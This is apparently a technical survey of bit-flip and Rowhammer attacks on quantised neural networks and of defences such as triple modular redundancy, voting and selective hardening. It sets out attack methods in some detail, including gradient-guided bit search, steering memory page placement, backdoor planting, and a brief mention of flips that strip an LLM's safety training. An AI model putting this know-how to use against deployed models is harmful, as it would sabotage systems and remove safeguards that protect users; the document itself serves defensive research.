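# Redundancy and selective hardening of neural networks against bit-flip attacks

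## How bit flips damage a network, and what a defence must withstand

A bit-flip attack sabotages a neural network by changing a few of the bits that store it in a computer's memory. The attacker leaves the training data and the inputs alone. The network gives wrong answers to ordinary inputs because some of its parameters no longer have the values set by training.

Redundancy and selective hardening are defences applied to the network itself. Redundancy adds whole copies of the network that vote on the output, extra neurons that share the same work, a small second network that checks the first, or decoy neurons that draw the attacker's flips. Selective hardening gives extra protection to the bits, neurons or layers where a fault does most harm. Both use extra memory or computing time, so a scheme must make attacks harder by enough to justify that overhead.

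### Weights and a single flip

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Training sets the weights, and afterwards the computer only reads them, so a changed weight can go unnoticed.

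Training normally produces weights with a fractional part and a wide range. To save space and time, many deployments round them to small integers. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, used a common scheme of this kind: each layer has one scale, equal to its largest weight divided by 127, and memory holds every weight as an 8-bit integer to be multiplied by that scale. These are quantised weights. The eight bits b7 to b0 encode the integer q as

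q = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

In a layer with scale 0.01, a weight stored as +5 (00000101) has a real value of 0.05. If the top bit flips, the stored value becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight becomes −1.23. Flipping the lowest bit would only have changed it to 0.04. Since the scale depends on the layer's largest weight, here 1.27, the top-bit flip turns a very small weight into one of the largest in the layer, with the wrong sign. The neuron's sum changes by −1.28 times the input on that connection, and later layers compute with the result.

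Weights in floating-point format, which stores a number as a fraction and an exponent, are far more fragile, because a flip in the exponent can multiply a weight by an enormous factor. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 models and found that most had at least one parameter in which flipping a particular bit would remove over 90% of the model's accuracy. Quantisation limits how far a flip can move a weight, which in the example always stays between −1.28 and 1.27. When Rakin, He and Fan flipped 100 random bits in a quantised ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11.7 million weights, it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. An attacker therefore has to choose carefully which bits to flip in a quantised network.

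### Progressive bit search

The standard way to choose which bits to flip is progressive bit search, which Rakin and colleagues introduced. The attacker works on a private copy of the network with a small batch of inputs (256 images in the ImageNet experiments). A loss function measures how far the damaged network's outputs are from the undamaged network's, so the attacker doesn't need true labels. Each round has four steps.

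1. The attacker runs the batch through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit, an estimate of how fast the loss would change if that bit changed. By the encoding above, this is the gradient for the weight, times the scale, times the bit's place value (−128 for the top bit), so high bits in influential weights come out on top.
2. In each layer the attacker takes the bit with the largest gradient in absolute value. If it is a 0 and the gradient is positive, or a 1 and the gradient is negative, flipping it should raise the loss.
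3. The attacker flips each layer's candidate in turn, measures the actual loss and restores the bit.
4. The attacker compares these losses across layers, makes the most damaging flip permanent, and starts the next round from the damaged network.

The search stops when accuracy has fallen far enough or the rounds run out. Each round takes one gradient computation and one trial per layer, whereas testing every bit of ResNet-18 would take 93.5 million trials. If no single flip raises the loss, the version in *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) tries combinations of two or more.

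Quantising reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 69.5%. A median of 13 bit flips across five trials then reduced it to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits but needed 11 flips. The number of flips varies considerably with the images the attacker has. For ResNet-32 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 set, five trials took 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips.

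The method is also greedy, in that it never reconsiders an earlier flip, so the number of flips it returns is enough to do the damage but need not be the smallest. A defence that raises this number has made one search less efficient, but a better search may need fewer flips.

### From a list of bits to a real memory

Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells, generally every 64 milliseconds. Rapid, repeated access to one row makes neighbouring rows leak faster, and a cell that loses enough charge before its next refresh changes value. Rowhammer attacks exploit this effect. A program running on the same machine as the network, even without administrator rights, can repeatedly access its own rows to flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to write.

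Such an attacker cannot flip any bit at will. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, hammered 128 megabytes of memory and could flip only 0.036% of the cells. Operating systems hand out memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, and one page holds 32,768 bits, or 4,096 quantised weights. To flip a chosen bit, the attacker must get its page placed where a weak cell lies at exactly the right offset and flips in the right direction. Tol and colleagues estimated the odds of finding a place from 34 weak cells per page and 32,768 candidate pages. For two chosen bits in the same page the chance is

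1 − (1 − 34/32,768 × 33/32,767)^32,768 ≈ 0.03

The same calculation gives practically 1 for one bit and 0.00003 for three, which is why the usual working limit is one flip per page.

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) introduced the first Rowhammer attack on quantised networks and accounted for the limits on which bits an attacker can flip. Its search ranks several bits in every layer, tests them all, and goes down the ranking until it finds one that the attacker's memory can flip. On a desktop machine with DDR3 memory, the attack reduced 12 pairings of network and dataset to roughly chance accuracy with between 2 and 24 flips. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.52% to 0.19% after 24 flips. VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.24% to 10.82% after 13 flips and 66 seconds of hammering. Unintended extra flips reduced the damage.

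Two results with 13 bit flips are easy to confuse. The 2019 experiment on ResNet-18 simulated its flips in software, though *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an attack on a real computer. The experiment that made 13 flips on real hardware attacked VGG-16.

### Wrecking every answer or redirecting a few

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning they aim to ruin accuracy on all inputs. An operator with a handful of test images would notice the damage. A targeted attack changes only some answers. *T-BFA* uses nearly the same search with a different loss, and distinguishes three goals: sending every input to one class, sending one class to another, and sending one class to another while keeping all other classes correct. With 27 flips, the attack made ResNet-18 classify every ImageNet picture of a hen as "goose", while overall accuracy was still 59.35%. The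 TA-LBF attack, one of those *DeepNcode* (2024) tests against, targets a single chosen input.

Bit flips can also plant a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave only when the input contains a pattern the attacker designed. Tol and colleagues planted one in a ResNet-20 by flipping 10 of its 2.2 million bits. The attack had a 92% success rate, and test accuracy stayed above 89%. For floating-point networks, *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) reports that one flip is enough and lowers accuracy by an average of 0.06%. A defence that detects only a collapse in accuracy would miss these attacks.

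Researchers have since applied the same methods to large language models. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports that an earlier attack, GenBFA, cut the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B from 67.3% to 0% with three bit flips. According to *TFL* (2026), the PrisonBreak attack needs fewer than 25 flips to bypass a model's safety training and make it produce harmful text.

In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage a single flip can do to an 8-bit language model. They collected 64 candidate bits per model from each of several search methods, some of which need no data, and flipped the bits one at a time in simulation. With the most damaging method, 62 of the 64 bits in Mistral-7B each cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions by half or more. Only one bit did so in Llama-2-7B, but the comparison makes Llama look more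 robust than it is. Its accuracy was 47.1% before any flip, so even a fall to pure guessing among four options would be a drop of only 47%, just short of half. In Gemma-2-2B, the same method found no bit that reduced accuracy by even a tenth, though progressive bit search found three that reduced it by half or more. The cap that quantisation puts on each weight protected ResNet-18 from most single flips, but it is evidently not enough for every model.

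### How long a fault lasts, and where it sits

A transient fault, such as an error in one multiplication, affects only a single run, and the same input gives the right answer on the next. A persistent fault stays in memory until something rewrites the weight. Rowhammer flips in stored weights are persistent, but they last only while the model stays loaded. They do not change the file on disk, so reloading the model repairs the damage, though an attacker can flip bits again.

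Whether a fault is transient or persistent determines which kinds of redundancy can work. Running the same network twice and comparing the answers catches a transient fault, because the two runs rarely go wrong in the same way. It doesn't catch a flipped weight if both runs read that weight from the same place, because both then give the same wrong answer. *DeepDyve* (2020), which pairs a network with a small checker, targets transient faults and treats those caused by an attacker as more severe than random ones.

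Faults can also strike outside the stored weights. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) lists lasers and clock glitches (brief disturbances of a chip's timing signal) as ways to inject faults, and neuron outputs and intermediate results as possible targets. Program code is another target. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a widely used mathematics library, one at a time, while the library ran ResNet-50. Only 85 reversals reduced accuracy and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts, so vulnerable spots are rare there too. But an attacker who finds one can disrupt the network without changing any weights. Three separately stored copies of a network may well fail together if they all call the same damaged library.

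Repairing a persistent fault requires an untampered copy of some or all of the weights. The attacker must not be able to reach this copy, so most repair schemes assume there is protected memory to hold it. Liu and colleagues keep theirs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the system that hardware isolates from other programs. Yao and colleagues suggest locking the most vulnerable layers into the processor's cache, where flips in main memory cannot affect them.

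Researchers disagree about how safe protected memory is. Rakin and colleagues list error-correcting memory and Intel's SGX, a well-known trusted execution environment, among the protections that Rowhammer has already defeated. Yao and colleagues say SGX does protect data held off the chip, but is slow for large models. Selective schemes exist because of this slowness, since a defender who could hold the whole network in protected memory without slowing it much would have little use for them.

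### Four opponents

A defence that does well against chance can fail against a person. Four opponents, in rising order of difficulty, cover the cases.

Random errors occur without an attacker, for example when a chip runs its memory at low voltage to save energy, the setting studied in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021). Their average effect is small, but the average can hide rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which three bits in every 10,000 flipped at random. The model stayed near normal in most trials, but in 26 its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. Replaying the flips separately showed that a single flip could cause such a collapse.

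The other three are the levels of knowledge that Liu and colleagues define. A basic attacker does not know that a defence exists, but has full access to the network's structure, weights and gradients and to part of its training data. Such access is plausible because many services run publicly available models and side channels can leak private ones.

An expert attacker knows the principle of the defence, perhaps including the algorithm that decides which neurons get special treatment, but not which neurons those are. An oracle attacker knows everything about the defence, including the exact locations of those neurons. Both are adaptive attackers, who plan around the defence. Liu and colleagues assume that no attacker, including the oracle, can tamper with the scheme's detector or clean copy.

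How easily an expert can become an oracle depends on the defence. If the defender chose the protected weights by a published ranking, an expert who holds the weights can probably recompute it and become an oracle. Knowing the algorithm is not enough if the choice depends on a secret random draw. *ObfusBFA* relies on such secrecy, assuming an attacker who knows the mechanism in detail but not the random numbers the defender generates at runtime.

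### Yardsticks

The schemes can be compared on five measures. Added memory is the extra storage as a share of the original. ResNet-18 takes up 11.7 megabytes in 8-bit form, so keeping three copies adds 23.4 megabytes, or 200%. Added computation is the extra arithmetic or time per answer. These can differ, because copies that run in parallel use more energy but don't necessarily take longer. Lost accuracy is the drop in correct answers that the defence causes when no fault is present.

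The coverage of a fault-detection scheme is the share of fault-caused wrong answers for which it raises an alarm. If a fault causes 200 wrong answers and the detector flags 180, coverage is 90%. A detector that always raised an alarm would have 100% coverage, so the figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

The flip count is the number of bits an attacker must flip to reach a stated goal, and it is the easiest of the five to misread. One paper reports a flip count of 13 for ResNet-18, which is a median that assumes every bit can be flipped. Another reports 24, which is the smallest number found under the limits of real memory. To measure what a defence adds, the counts with and without it must be taken with the same goal, search and memory limits.

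Extra flips also don't always add much work for an attacker. Yao and colleagues found three different sets of bits that ruin VGG-16, with 13, 18 and 20 flips. Hammering them took 66, 82 and 96 seconds, or about four seconds per additional flip on average. Their memory was unusually vulnerable, though. When they cut the list of flippable cells to a thousandth, to imitate a sturdier chip, the attacks on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 fell short of their goal. Requiring more flips protects a network mainly when the memory it runs in has few usable ones. Rowhammer is no longer confined to main memory, as *GPUHammer* demonstrated on an NVIDIA graphics card.

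## Keeping whole copies and taking a majority vote

The most direct way to protect a network against a flipped bit is to keep more than one copy of it. In dual modular redundancy (DMR), the system keeps or runs two copies and raises an alarm when they differ. The comparison doesn't show which copy is wrong, so DMR alone cannot repair the error, as *MILR* (2020) notes in its review of repair methods. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third copy, and the system uses the value that at least two copies share.

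A majority vote among N copies is right as long as fewer than half of them are wrong, so five copies can tolerate two wrong copies. Designers usually choose an odd N to avoid ties. An entry from EPFL dates the first use of triple modular redundancy (TMR), the three-copy version, in a computer to SAPO, a Czechoslovak machine of the 1950s.

For a single bit, the voter is a tiny circuit. Given the copies a, b and c, it outputs

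(a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (a AND c)

which is 1 exactly when at least two copies are 1.

### What the copies vote on

A designer can apply the vote to stored bits, whole weights or the network's final answers. *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes keeping three copies of each parameter in on-chip memory. Whenever the processor fetches a parameter, a voting circuit reads all three copies and passes on the majority. This triples parameter storage and reads, but the network still computes each answer only once.

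In *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025) take the majority over whole weights instead of individual bits. They triplicate only the most important 1% of weights, but the same vote would work for a full network. Voting on weights and voting on bits can give different results. Suppose a weight of +5 is stored as 00000101, and the top bit flips in copy A and the lowest bit in copy B. The three copies now hold −123, 4 and 5, so a vote on whole weights finds no majority. A vote on bits recovers 5, because at most one copy is wrong at each position.

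Whole-weight voting does better when the top bit flips in both A and B and the lowest bit also flips in A. The copies then hold −124, −123 and 5. Bit voting outputs −123 without warning, while whole-weight voting again finds no majority and can raise an alarm. *Hierarchical Triple-Modular Redundancy (H-TMR) Network For Digital Systems* (Alagoz, 2009) cites earlier work that found advantages in voting on whole words.

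The operator can vote on answers by storing several complete models, running each on the same input and taking the most common class. With three models, this triples the arithmetic as well as the memory, but the result is still correct however many bits flip in one model, as long as the other two agree on the right answer. The models don't have to be identical.

Many chips described as redundant store only one set of weights. They duplicate or triplicate the arithmetic units but feed them all from that set, so a flipped weight causes the same error in every unit. If a bit flip changes a weight from 0.05 to −1.23 and the input is 2, all three units in a triplicated design compute −2.46 instead of 0.10, and the voter accepts the wrong result because they agree.

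*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip of this kind for satellites. Its two halves do the same calculation and a checker compares the results. Both halves receive the same weights, however, so the chip relies on an error-correcting code for errors in memory, with 7 check bits for every 32 bits of data. *ReaLM* (2025), which protects the arithmetic of language models, explicitly assumes that memory delivers the right data. Fault-tolerance figures for such designs are therefore little evidence of how well they withstand flips in stored weights.

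### Random errors

Suppose each stored bit is wrong with probability p, independently of all others. A voted bit is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each copy of a bit flips independently with probability p, a majority vote over three copies is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is smaller than p whenever p is below one half, and much smaller when p is small. A network with 22 million 8-bit weights has 176 million bits. If p is one in a million, about 176 bits are wrong without voting. Three copies together contain about 528 wrong bits, but two of them almost never fall on the same position, so the expected number of wrong bits after voting is 176,000,000 × 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 0.0005. With five copies, the leading term of the error probability is 10p³, and the expected number drops to about 2 ×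 10⁻⁹.

In the same example, voting on whole weights does slightly worse than voting on individual bits. An average of about 0.004 weights have errors in two copies. In seven out of eight such cases, the errors are at different bit positions, so a vote on whole weights has no majority, whereas a vote on each bit would recover the correct value.

How much voting helps depends on how fragile the network is. A quantised ResNet-18 lost less than a percentage point of accuracy to 100 random flips, so for such a network voting mainly prevents rare severe failures. By contrast, the worst OPT-125M trial in *Rotated Robustness* ended with a perplexity of 6,442. At the error rate of those trials, voting would correct all but about nine of every 10,000 wrong bits.

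The formula also assumes that the copies get repaired. Voting on each read gives the network the right value but leaves the wrong bit in memory, so p grows with the time since the last repair. If p grows tenfold, the number of wrong bits after voting grows a hundredfold. Tedeschi and colleagues mention ECON-T, a compression chip for a particle detector at CERN, which keeps three copies of the blocks that hold its fixed settings and corrects them automatically so that errors in the weights don't build up.

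### A deliberate attacker

Keeping three copies cuts random errors by a factor of more than 300,000, because they seldom hit the same bit in two copies. It only doubles the number of flips an attacker needs, because he can deliberately flip the same bit in two of the three. If k flips ruin the unprotected network, an attacker needs 2k with three copies and k(N + 1)/2 with any odd number N of copies. ResNet-18 was ruined by 13 flips, so it would take 26 with three copies and 39 with five. An 8-bit LLaMA3-8B was ruined by three flips and would take six with three copies.

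An attacker who doesn't know about the copies and damages only one achieves nothing, because the other two outvote it. TMR relies on no other secret, so an attacker who knows about the copies can run the ordinary progressive bit search on one and then flip each bit it finds in two of the three. In the Rowhammer attack on VGG-16, each additional flip took about four seconds, so another 13 would take less than a minute.

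An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs as many flips against DMR as against three copies, because he must change both DMR copies in the same way. The third copy mainly keeps the network running after an attack on one copy. Since Rowhammer doesn't change the file on disk, an operator who can tolerate a short interruption could keep two copies in memory and reload the model from disk whenever they differ.

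With output voting, the attacker must still ruin two of three models, but he can flip a different set of bits in each. Several sets can ruin the same network, as with VGG-16, so he can choose those that suit the available memory. If the two damaged models make the same mistake, they outvote the healthy one, but if their mistakes differ, the vote has no majority and the operator at least learns that something is wrong.

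### How much scarce flippable cells help

Bit voting protects a network more than the doubled flip count suggests, because the attacker must flip the same bit in two copies and most memory cells don't flip. If 1% of cells can flip and the copies are placed randomly in memory, the chance that a given bit can flip in at least two of three copies is 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03%. For ResNet-18, which has 93.5 million bits, this reduces the number of bits an attacker can change from 935,000 to about 28,000.

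Real memory usually has far fewer weak cells. Tol and colleagues measured 0.036% of cells as weak. At that rate, an attacker could change about 34,000 bits in a single copy of ResNet-18 but only about 36 after voting. Those 36 would be scattered at random, so hardly any would be useful to the attacker. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, cite tests of 40 DDR4 memory modules that found between 0.11 and 2,065 flippable bits per million, with a median of 33. On the median module, the expected number of bits an attacker could change after voting is 0.3.

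These figures assume that the attacker has no influence over where the operating system places the copies in memory, but a capable attacker can influence this. He first hammers his own memory to find which physical pages have weak cells and where those cells are. Then he frees selected pages just before the network loads, so that the operating system assigns them to the network. This works because Linux reuses recently freed pages first.

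Abumandour and colleagues give a formula for the attacker's chances. He has scanned m physical pages, a fraction p of cells can flip, and he needs r exact bits, each on a different page of the model. If he divides the scanned pages evenly, each of the r bits has m/r candidates. The chance that none of them has a weak cell at the right offset is (1 − p)^(m/r), so the chance of placing all r bits is

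P = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

For ResNet-18, r is 13 without voting and 26 with three copies. The formula then gives the following:

| Flippable bits per million | Memory scanned | Chance of placing 13 bits | Chance of placing 26 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (median module) | 1 GiB | 0.00008 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 33 (median module) | 16 GiB | above 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 360 (rate found by Tol and colleagues) | 1 GiB | 0.99 | 0.50 |
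| 2,065 (worst module) | 1 GiB | almost 1 | almost 1 |

With fixed placement and 360 flippable bits per million, voting left the attacker only 36 random positions. If he controls placement, he has an even chance of getting all 26 bits he wants. On the median module, voting is a serious obstacle to an attacker who has scanned 1 GiB, but a much smaller one to an attacker who has scanned 16 GiB. The formula overstates the attacker's chances by treating placement as perfectly reliable. It also understates them by fixing his list of bits in advance, since a search like DeepHammer's can swap in other bits that the memory can flip.

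CoarseHammer, the attack that Abumandour and colleagues propose, does not need to flip exact bits. Quantised networks keep a few small groups of numbers at high precision, such as the biases (constants added to each neuron's sum) in image classifiers and the normalisation weights in language models. In six classifiers, the squared change in output scores from a random flip was 65 to 12,000 times as large in a typical bias group as in a typical group of 8-bit weights. CoarseHammer can therefore use any flip that lands in these high-precision groups. In simulations where every chosen bit flipped, the median successful run needed 2 to 4 flips on four of the classifiers and 24 on the hardest language model.

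Voting on each bit would take away much of the attacker's freedom to choose which bits to flip, since a flip would change the result only if the same bit also flipped in a second copy. The vote would have to cover the biases and normalisation weights too, because a scheme that triplicates only the 8-bit weights leaves them unprotected. Voting on the models' outputs gives much less protection, because the attacker can damage each model with whatever flips he gets, even if they differ between models.

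### When copies fail together

Three copies protect a network only if one event cannot corrupt two of them or bypass the vote. The voter is the obvious weak point. In the design by Tedeschi and colleagues, nearly all the remaining wrong results came from faults in the voters or the error-correction circuits. They propose hardening these parts at the circuit level, which is practical because the parts are small. If the voter is software, a bit flip in its code could make it ignore two of the copies. But a software voter is small enough to fit in protected memory, which might not be practical for a whole network.

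Adding more voters in a hierarchy still leaves the result dependent on one final voter. Alagoz analyses hierarchical TMR, in which nine copies vote in three groups of three and a final voter takes the majority of the group results. If each copy fails with small probability p, the failure rate falls to about 27p⁴. But an attacker can change a bit by making matching flips in two copies in each of two groups, four flips in total, whereas a single vote among all nine copies would require five.

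Memory deduplication, a feature of some operating systems, can undo replication completely because it keeps only one physical page for all pages with identical contents. Hong and colleagues describe how it could let an attacker damage a victim's model by flipping bits in the attacker's own copy of the same public model. Three identical copies of a network could easily be merged in this way, and a single flip would then corrupt all three. To prevent this, the operator has to switch deduplication off for this memory or encode each copy differently.

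Physically separating the copies guards against faults that strike one place. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026), the Boeing 777's flight computers have separate power supplies and communication paths, and use different processors and compilers. Tedeschi and colleagues separate their two calculations in time, by one clock cycle, so that a brief disturbance does not hit both at the same step. For stored networks, putting the copies on different machines gives the strongest separation. CoarseHammer's placement method, for example, requires the attacker to run on the same processor as the victim, so an attacker would have to get onto two machines.

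On a single machine, storing copies of a weight on different pages can help a Rowhammer attacker, who can then look for a suitable place for each copy. If two copies share a page, the attacker needs one physical page with weak cells at both offsets. Tol and colleagues put the chance of this at about 3%. With three copies on the page, the attacker can choose any two, which raises the chance to roughly 10%. However, one damaged memory row could hit all three copies when they share a page, so this arrangement protects less well against ordinary hardware failures.

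### Copies that differ

Identical copies share the same vulnerable bits. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) warns that they could all fail in the same way and recommends N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task. For neural networks, the versions can differ in architecture, training data or random starting weights. Such models can't vote on individual bits, so they vote on answers. An attacker using progressive bit search has to obtain the weights of at least two models and search each one.

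A majority vote works only if the models are properly independent. Hong and colleagues compared a floating-point model with a version fine-tuned from it. The two shared all the vulnerable parameters in the layers that fine-tuning left unchanged and more than half of those in the retrained layers. Three fine-tuned versions of one public model would probably share many weak points too. Models with different trained weights can also share vulnerable bits in their program code, as *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) found for networks compiled into executable programs.

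Even full independence between the networks does not help much against CoarseHammer, an attack that doesn't use the weights' values. Abumandour and colleagues tested it on a network paired with a smaller, different checker network. After 20 flips in each, the two gave the same answer on only 1% of inputs. The attacker has to know both architectures but doesn't need to run a separate search for each.

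Different models can also disagree when there is no hardware fault. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tested pairs of networks that stored their weights and neuron outputs with different numbers of bits, and had to count "undecided" as a third result alongside right and wrong answers. A disagreement between such networks may just mean the input is hard, whereas any difference between identical networks points to a hardware fault.

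When models disagree, their majority decision can be easier to overturn. *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* defines voting robustness as the smallest number of models whose answers must change to alter the group's decision. This number is two when three models agree, but it can be one when they split two to one. Suppose three models are each right on 90% of inputs and make independent errors. Their majority is then right on 97.2% of inputs. If an attacker makes one model always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens on 81% of inputs. Bit flips in one model can therefore do noticeable damage. Real models tend to make errors on the same inputs, so both the gain from voting and the loss from the attack would be smaller.

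The voting rule also affects how easily an attacker can change the result. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) compares several rules for three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. It covers recognition errors in self-driving cars and doesn't test bit flips. Under weighted voting, some models count for more, and if one has over half the total weight, an attacker needs to corrupt only that model to control the result. Soft voting adds up the models' confidence in each class, so a damaged model that is 100% sure of a wrong class beats two healthy models that are each 45% sure of the right one. A plain majority vote is safer in this respect.

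The one clear benefit of diversity is better accuracy in normal use, since three identical copies all make the same mistakes. *NAPER* (2025) argues that TMR often reduces accuracy on small devices that must answer quickly, and proposes a group of different models that together are more accurate than any one of them.

### What full replication costs

Full TMR adds 200% to storage and can add about as much to time and energy. Tedeschi and colleagues report measurements from an accelerator that Syed and colleagues built on a reprogrammable chip. Its three identical units either work on separate tasks or repeat the same task and vote. In voting mode, energy per answer rose from 9.8 to 29.9 microjoules and time from 5.21 to 15.7 microseconds. Total power rose by 2.4%, because all three units were busy in both modes.

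Tedeschi and colleagues' chip uses dual modular redundancy (DMR), which the operator can turn on or off. Its grid of 16 processing elements either works at full speed or splits into two halves that check each other. Supporting both modes added 15% to the accelerator's area. In checking mode, throughput fell by 48% and energy per layer rose by 88 to 123%. ResNet-8, a small image classifier, took 1.83 milliseconds per image in this mode instead of 0.94.

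They injected 100,000 random faults per test into a simulation of the circuit. In the unprotected version, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults led to wrong results, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% in the protected one. DMR can repair errors here because the faults are transient, so the chip can repeat the part of the calculation where the halves give different results. One repetition added 5.86% to the running time on a small test layer and 0.48% on a larger one. In *FORTALESA*, Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin (2025) present another accelerator, whose operator can switch between three modes while it runs. Switching makes sense when only some tasks are critical, but a network under attack may need protection all the time.

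Earlier attempts to duplicate only part of the work also added considerable overhead. *DeepDyve* cites one that needed 40% extra computation to detect 60% of fault-caused errors on CIFAR-10. None of these experiments runs a bit-search attack on fully triplicated weights, so the claim that an attacker needs 2k flips rests only on the derivation.

### Language models and occasional comparison

Reading three copies of the weights slows large language models in particular. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a typical model reads nearly all its weights from memory and does little arithmetic with each. When it serves one user at a time, memory speed therefore limits how fast it can answer. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights occupies 8 gigabytes. Memory that delivers 1,000 gigabytes per second takes 8 milliseconds to supply them, which allows at most 125 tokens per second. If the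 processor must fetch three copies to vote on them, each token takes at least 24 milliseconds and the limit drops to about 42 tokens per second.

Serving many users at once reduces the penalty, because the processor can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. The penalty is also smaller for image classifiers, which apply the same weights at many places in an image. But the two extra copies still occupy 16 gigabytes that the operator could otherwise use to serve more people.

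*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a move away from duplicating all computation towards checks that add less overhead. One of these, RetryTrigger, detects unusual patterns while a model is generating text and reruns the suspicious steps. It suppresses up to 95.33% of silent hardware errors and adds 4.12% to the running time. However, it targets transient faults, and rerunning a step does not repair a flipped weight.

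An operator can avoid most of the extra reading by running the model from one copy while a background program periodically reads all three and overwrites any bit that differs from the other two. In the 8-gigabyte example, each comparison reads 24 gigabytes, which takes 24 milliseconds of memory time. One comparison a minute uses 0.04% of the available time, but the memory overhead is still 200%.

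The working copy has no protection between comparisons, and k flips are enough to ruin it, so the interval between comparisons has to be short compared with the time the attack takes. The attack on VGG-16 took several seconds per flip, so a check every second would undo most flips before the next one arrived. Checking this often would help less with a model that a single flip can ruin, such as the 8-bit Mistral-7B, which could give bad answers until the next check.

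An attacker who makes the same flip in two of the three copies within one interval can also corrupt the third, because the background program finds the wrong value in the majority and writes it over the last correct copy. Checking the working copy against a clean copy or checksums in protected memory avoids this, and checksums take up far less space than two more networks.

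## Finding the weights, neurons and layers that matter most

Full replication uses as much memory for a weight that hardly affects the network's outputs as for one whose corruption can ruin the network. To protect only the dangerous weights, a defender first needs a sensitivity ranking, which orders bits, weights, neurons or layers by how much damage a fault in each one does. Attackers need a similar ranking, so several of the methods below come from attack papers.

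The obvious way to find the most important bits is to flip each one in turn, measure the accuracy and flip it back. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that this would take 503 days for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Testing every pair of bits would take over a hundred million times as long. In practice, researchers either test a sample of the possible faults or estimate the damage without flipping any bits.

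### Injecting random errors

Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, used sampling to rank the feature maps of 11 image classifiers. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one filter (a small set of weights) produces as it slides across the image. A ranking of single neurons would have been less stable, because an object that moves to another part of the image activates different neurons in the same map.

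Each map's vulnerability is the product of two probabilities:

V = (chance that an error arises in this map) × (chance that the error changes the answer)

For the first factor, Mahmoud and colleagues used the map's share of the network's multiplications. They estimated the second by corrupting the values of randomly chosen neurons in the map, one at a time, and counting how often the network then misclassified an image it had previously got right.

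Wrong answers are rare, so this count takes many trials to settle. Mahmoud and colleagues found it quicker to measure how far each error moves the loss, whether or not the answer changes:

Δloss = (1/N) × Σ |loss with error i − loss without error|

For ResNet-50, injecting 256 errors per map gave almost the same ranking as injecting 2,048. The larger run injected about 54 million errors across the network's 26,560 maps and took 35.5 hours on one graphics processor.

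They also tried six scores that need no injected errors. For ResNet-50, the average size of a map's outputs took about a minute to compute, and the average gradient took 2.5 hours. Another score estimates how easily noise in a map would make a wrong class score higher than the right one. It took over 15 hours because it needs a separate gradient computation for every wrong class. The six scores varied widely in accuracy, and injection with Δloss gave the best rankings.

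On average, random errors in 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the wrong answers. In a network like ResNet-50, 30% is still thousands of maps.

### Gradients and curvature

A gradient scores all the weights at once. If g is the gradient of the loss for some weight, and a fault changes that weight by Δ, the first-order estimate of the damage is

change in loss ≈ g × Δ

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient g for every weight. Liu and colleagues point out that g is the output of the neuron that feeds the weight, multiplied by an error signal from the neuron that the weight feeds. If the feeding neuron outputs zero for every image in the batch, all its outgoing weights get a gradient of zero, even if they matter a lot for other images.

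The first-order estimate has two other problems. A bit flip can change a weight by a large amount, such as from 0.05 to −1.23, and the slope of the loss at the old value may be a poor guide to the loss at the new one. Training also drives the average gradient towards zero, so for a well-trained network the estimated harm can be close to zero for every change.

The second-order estimate adds the curvature of the loss:

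change in loss ≈ Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

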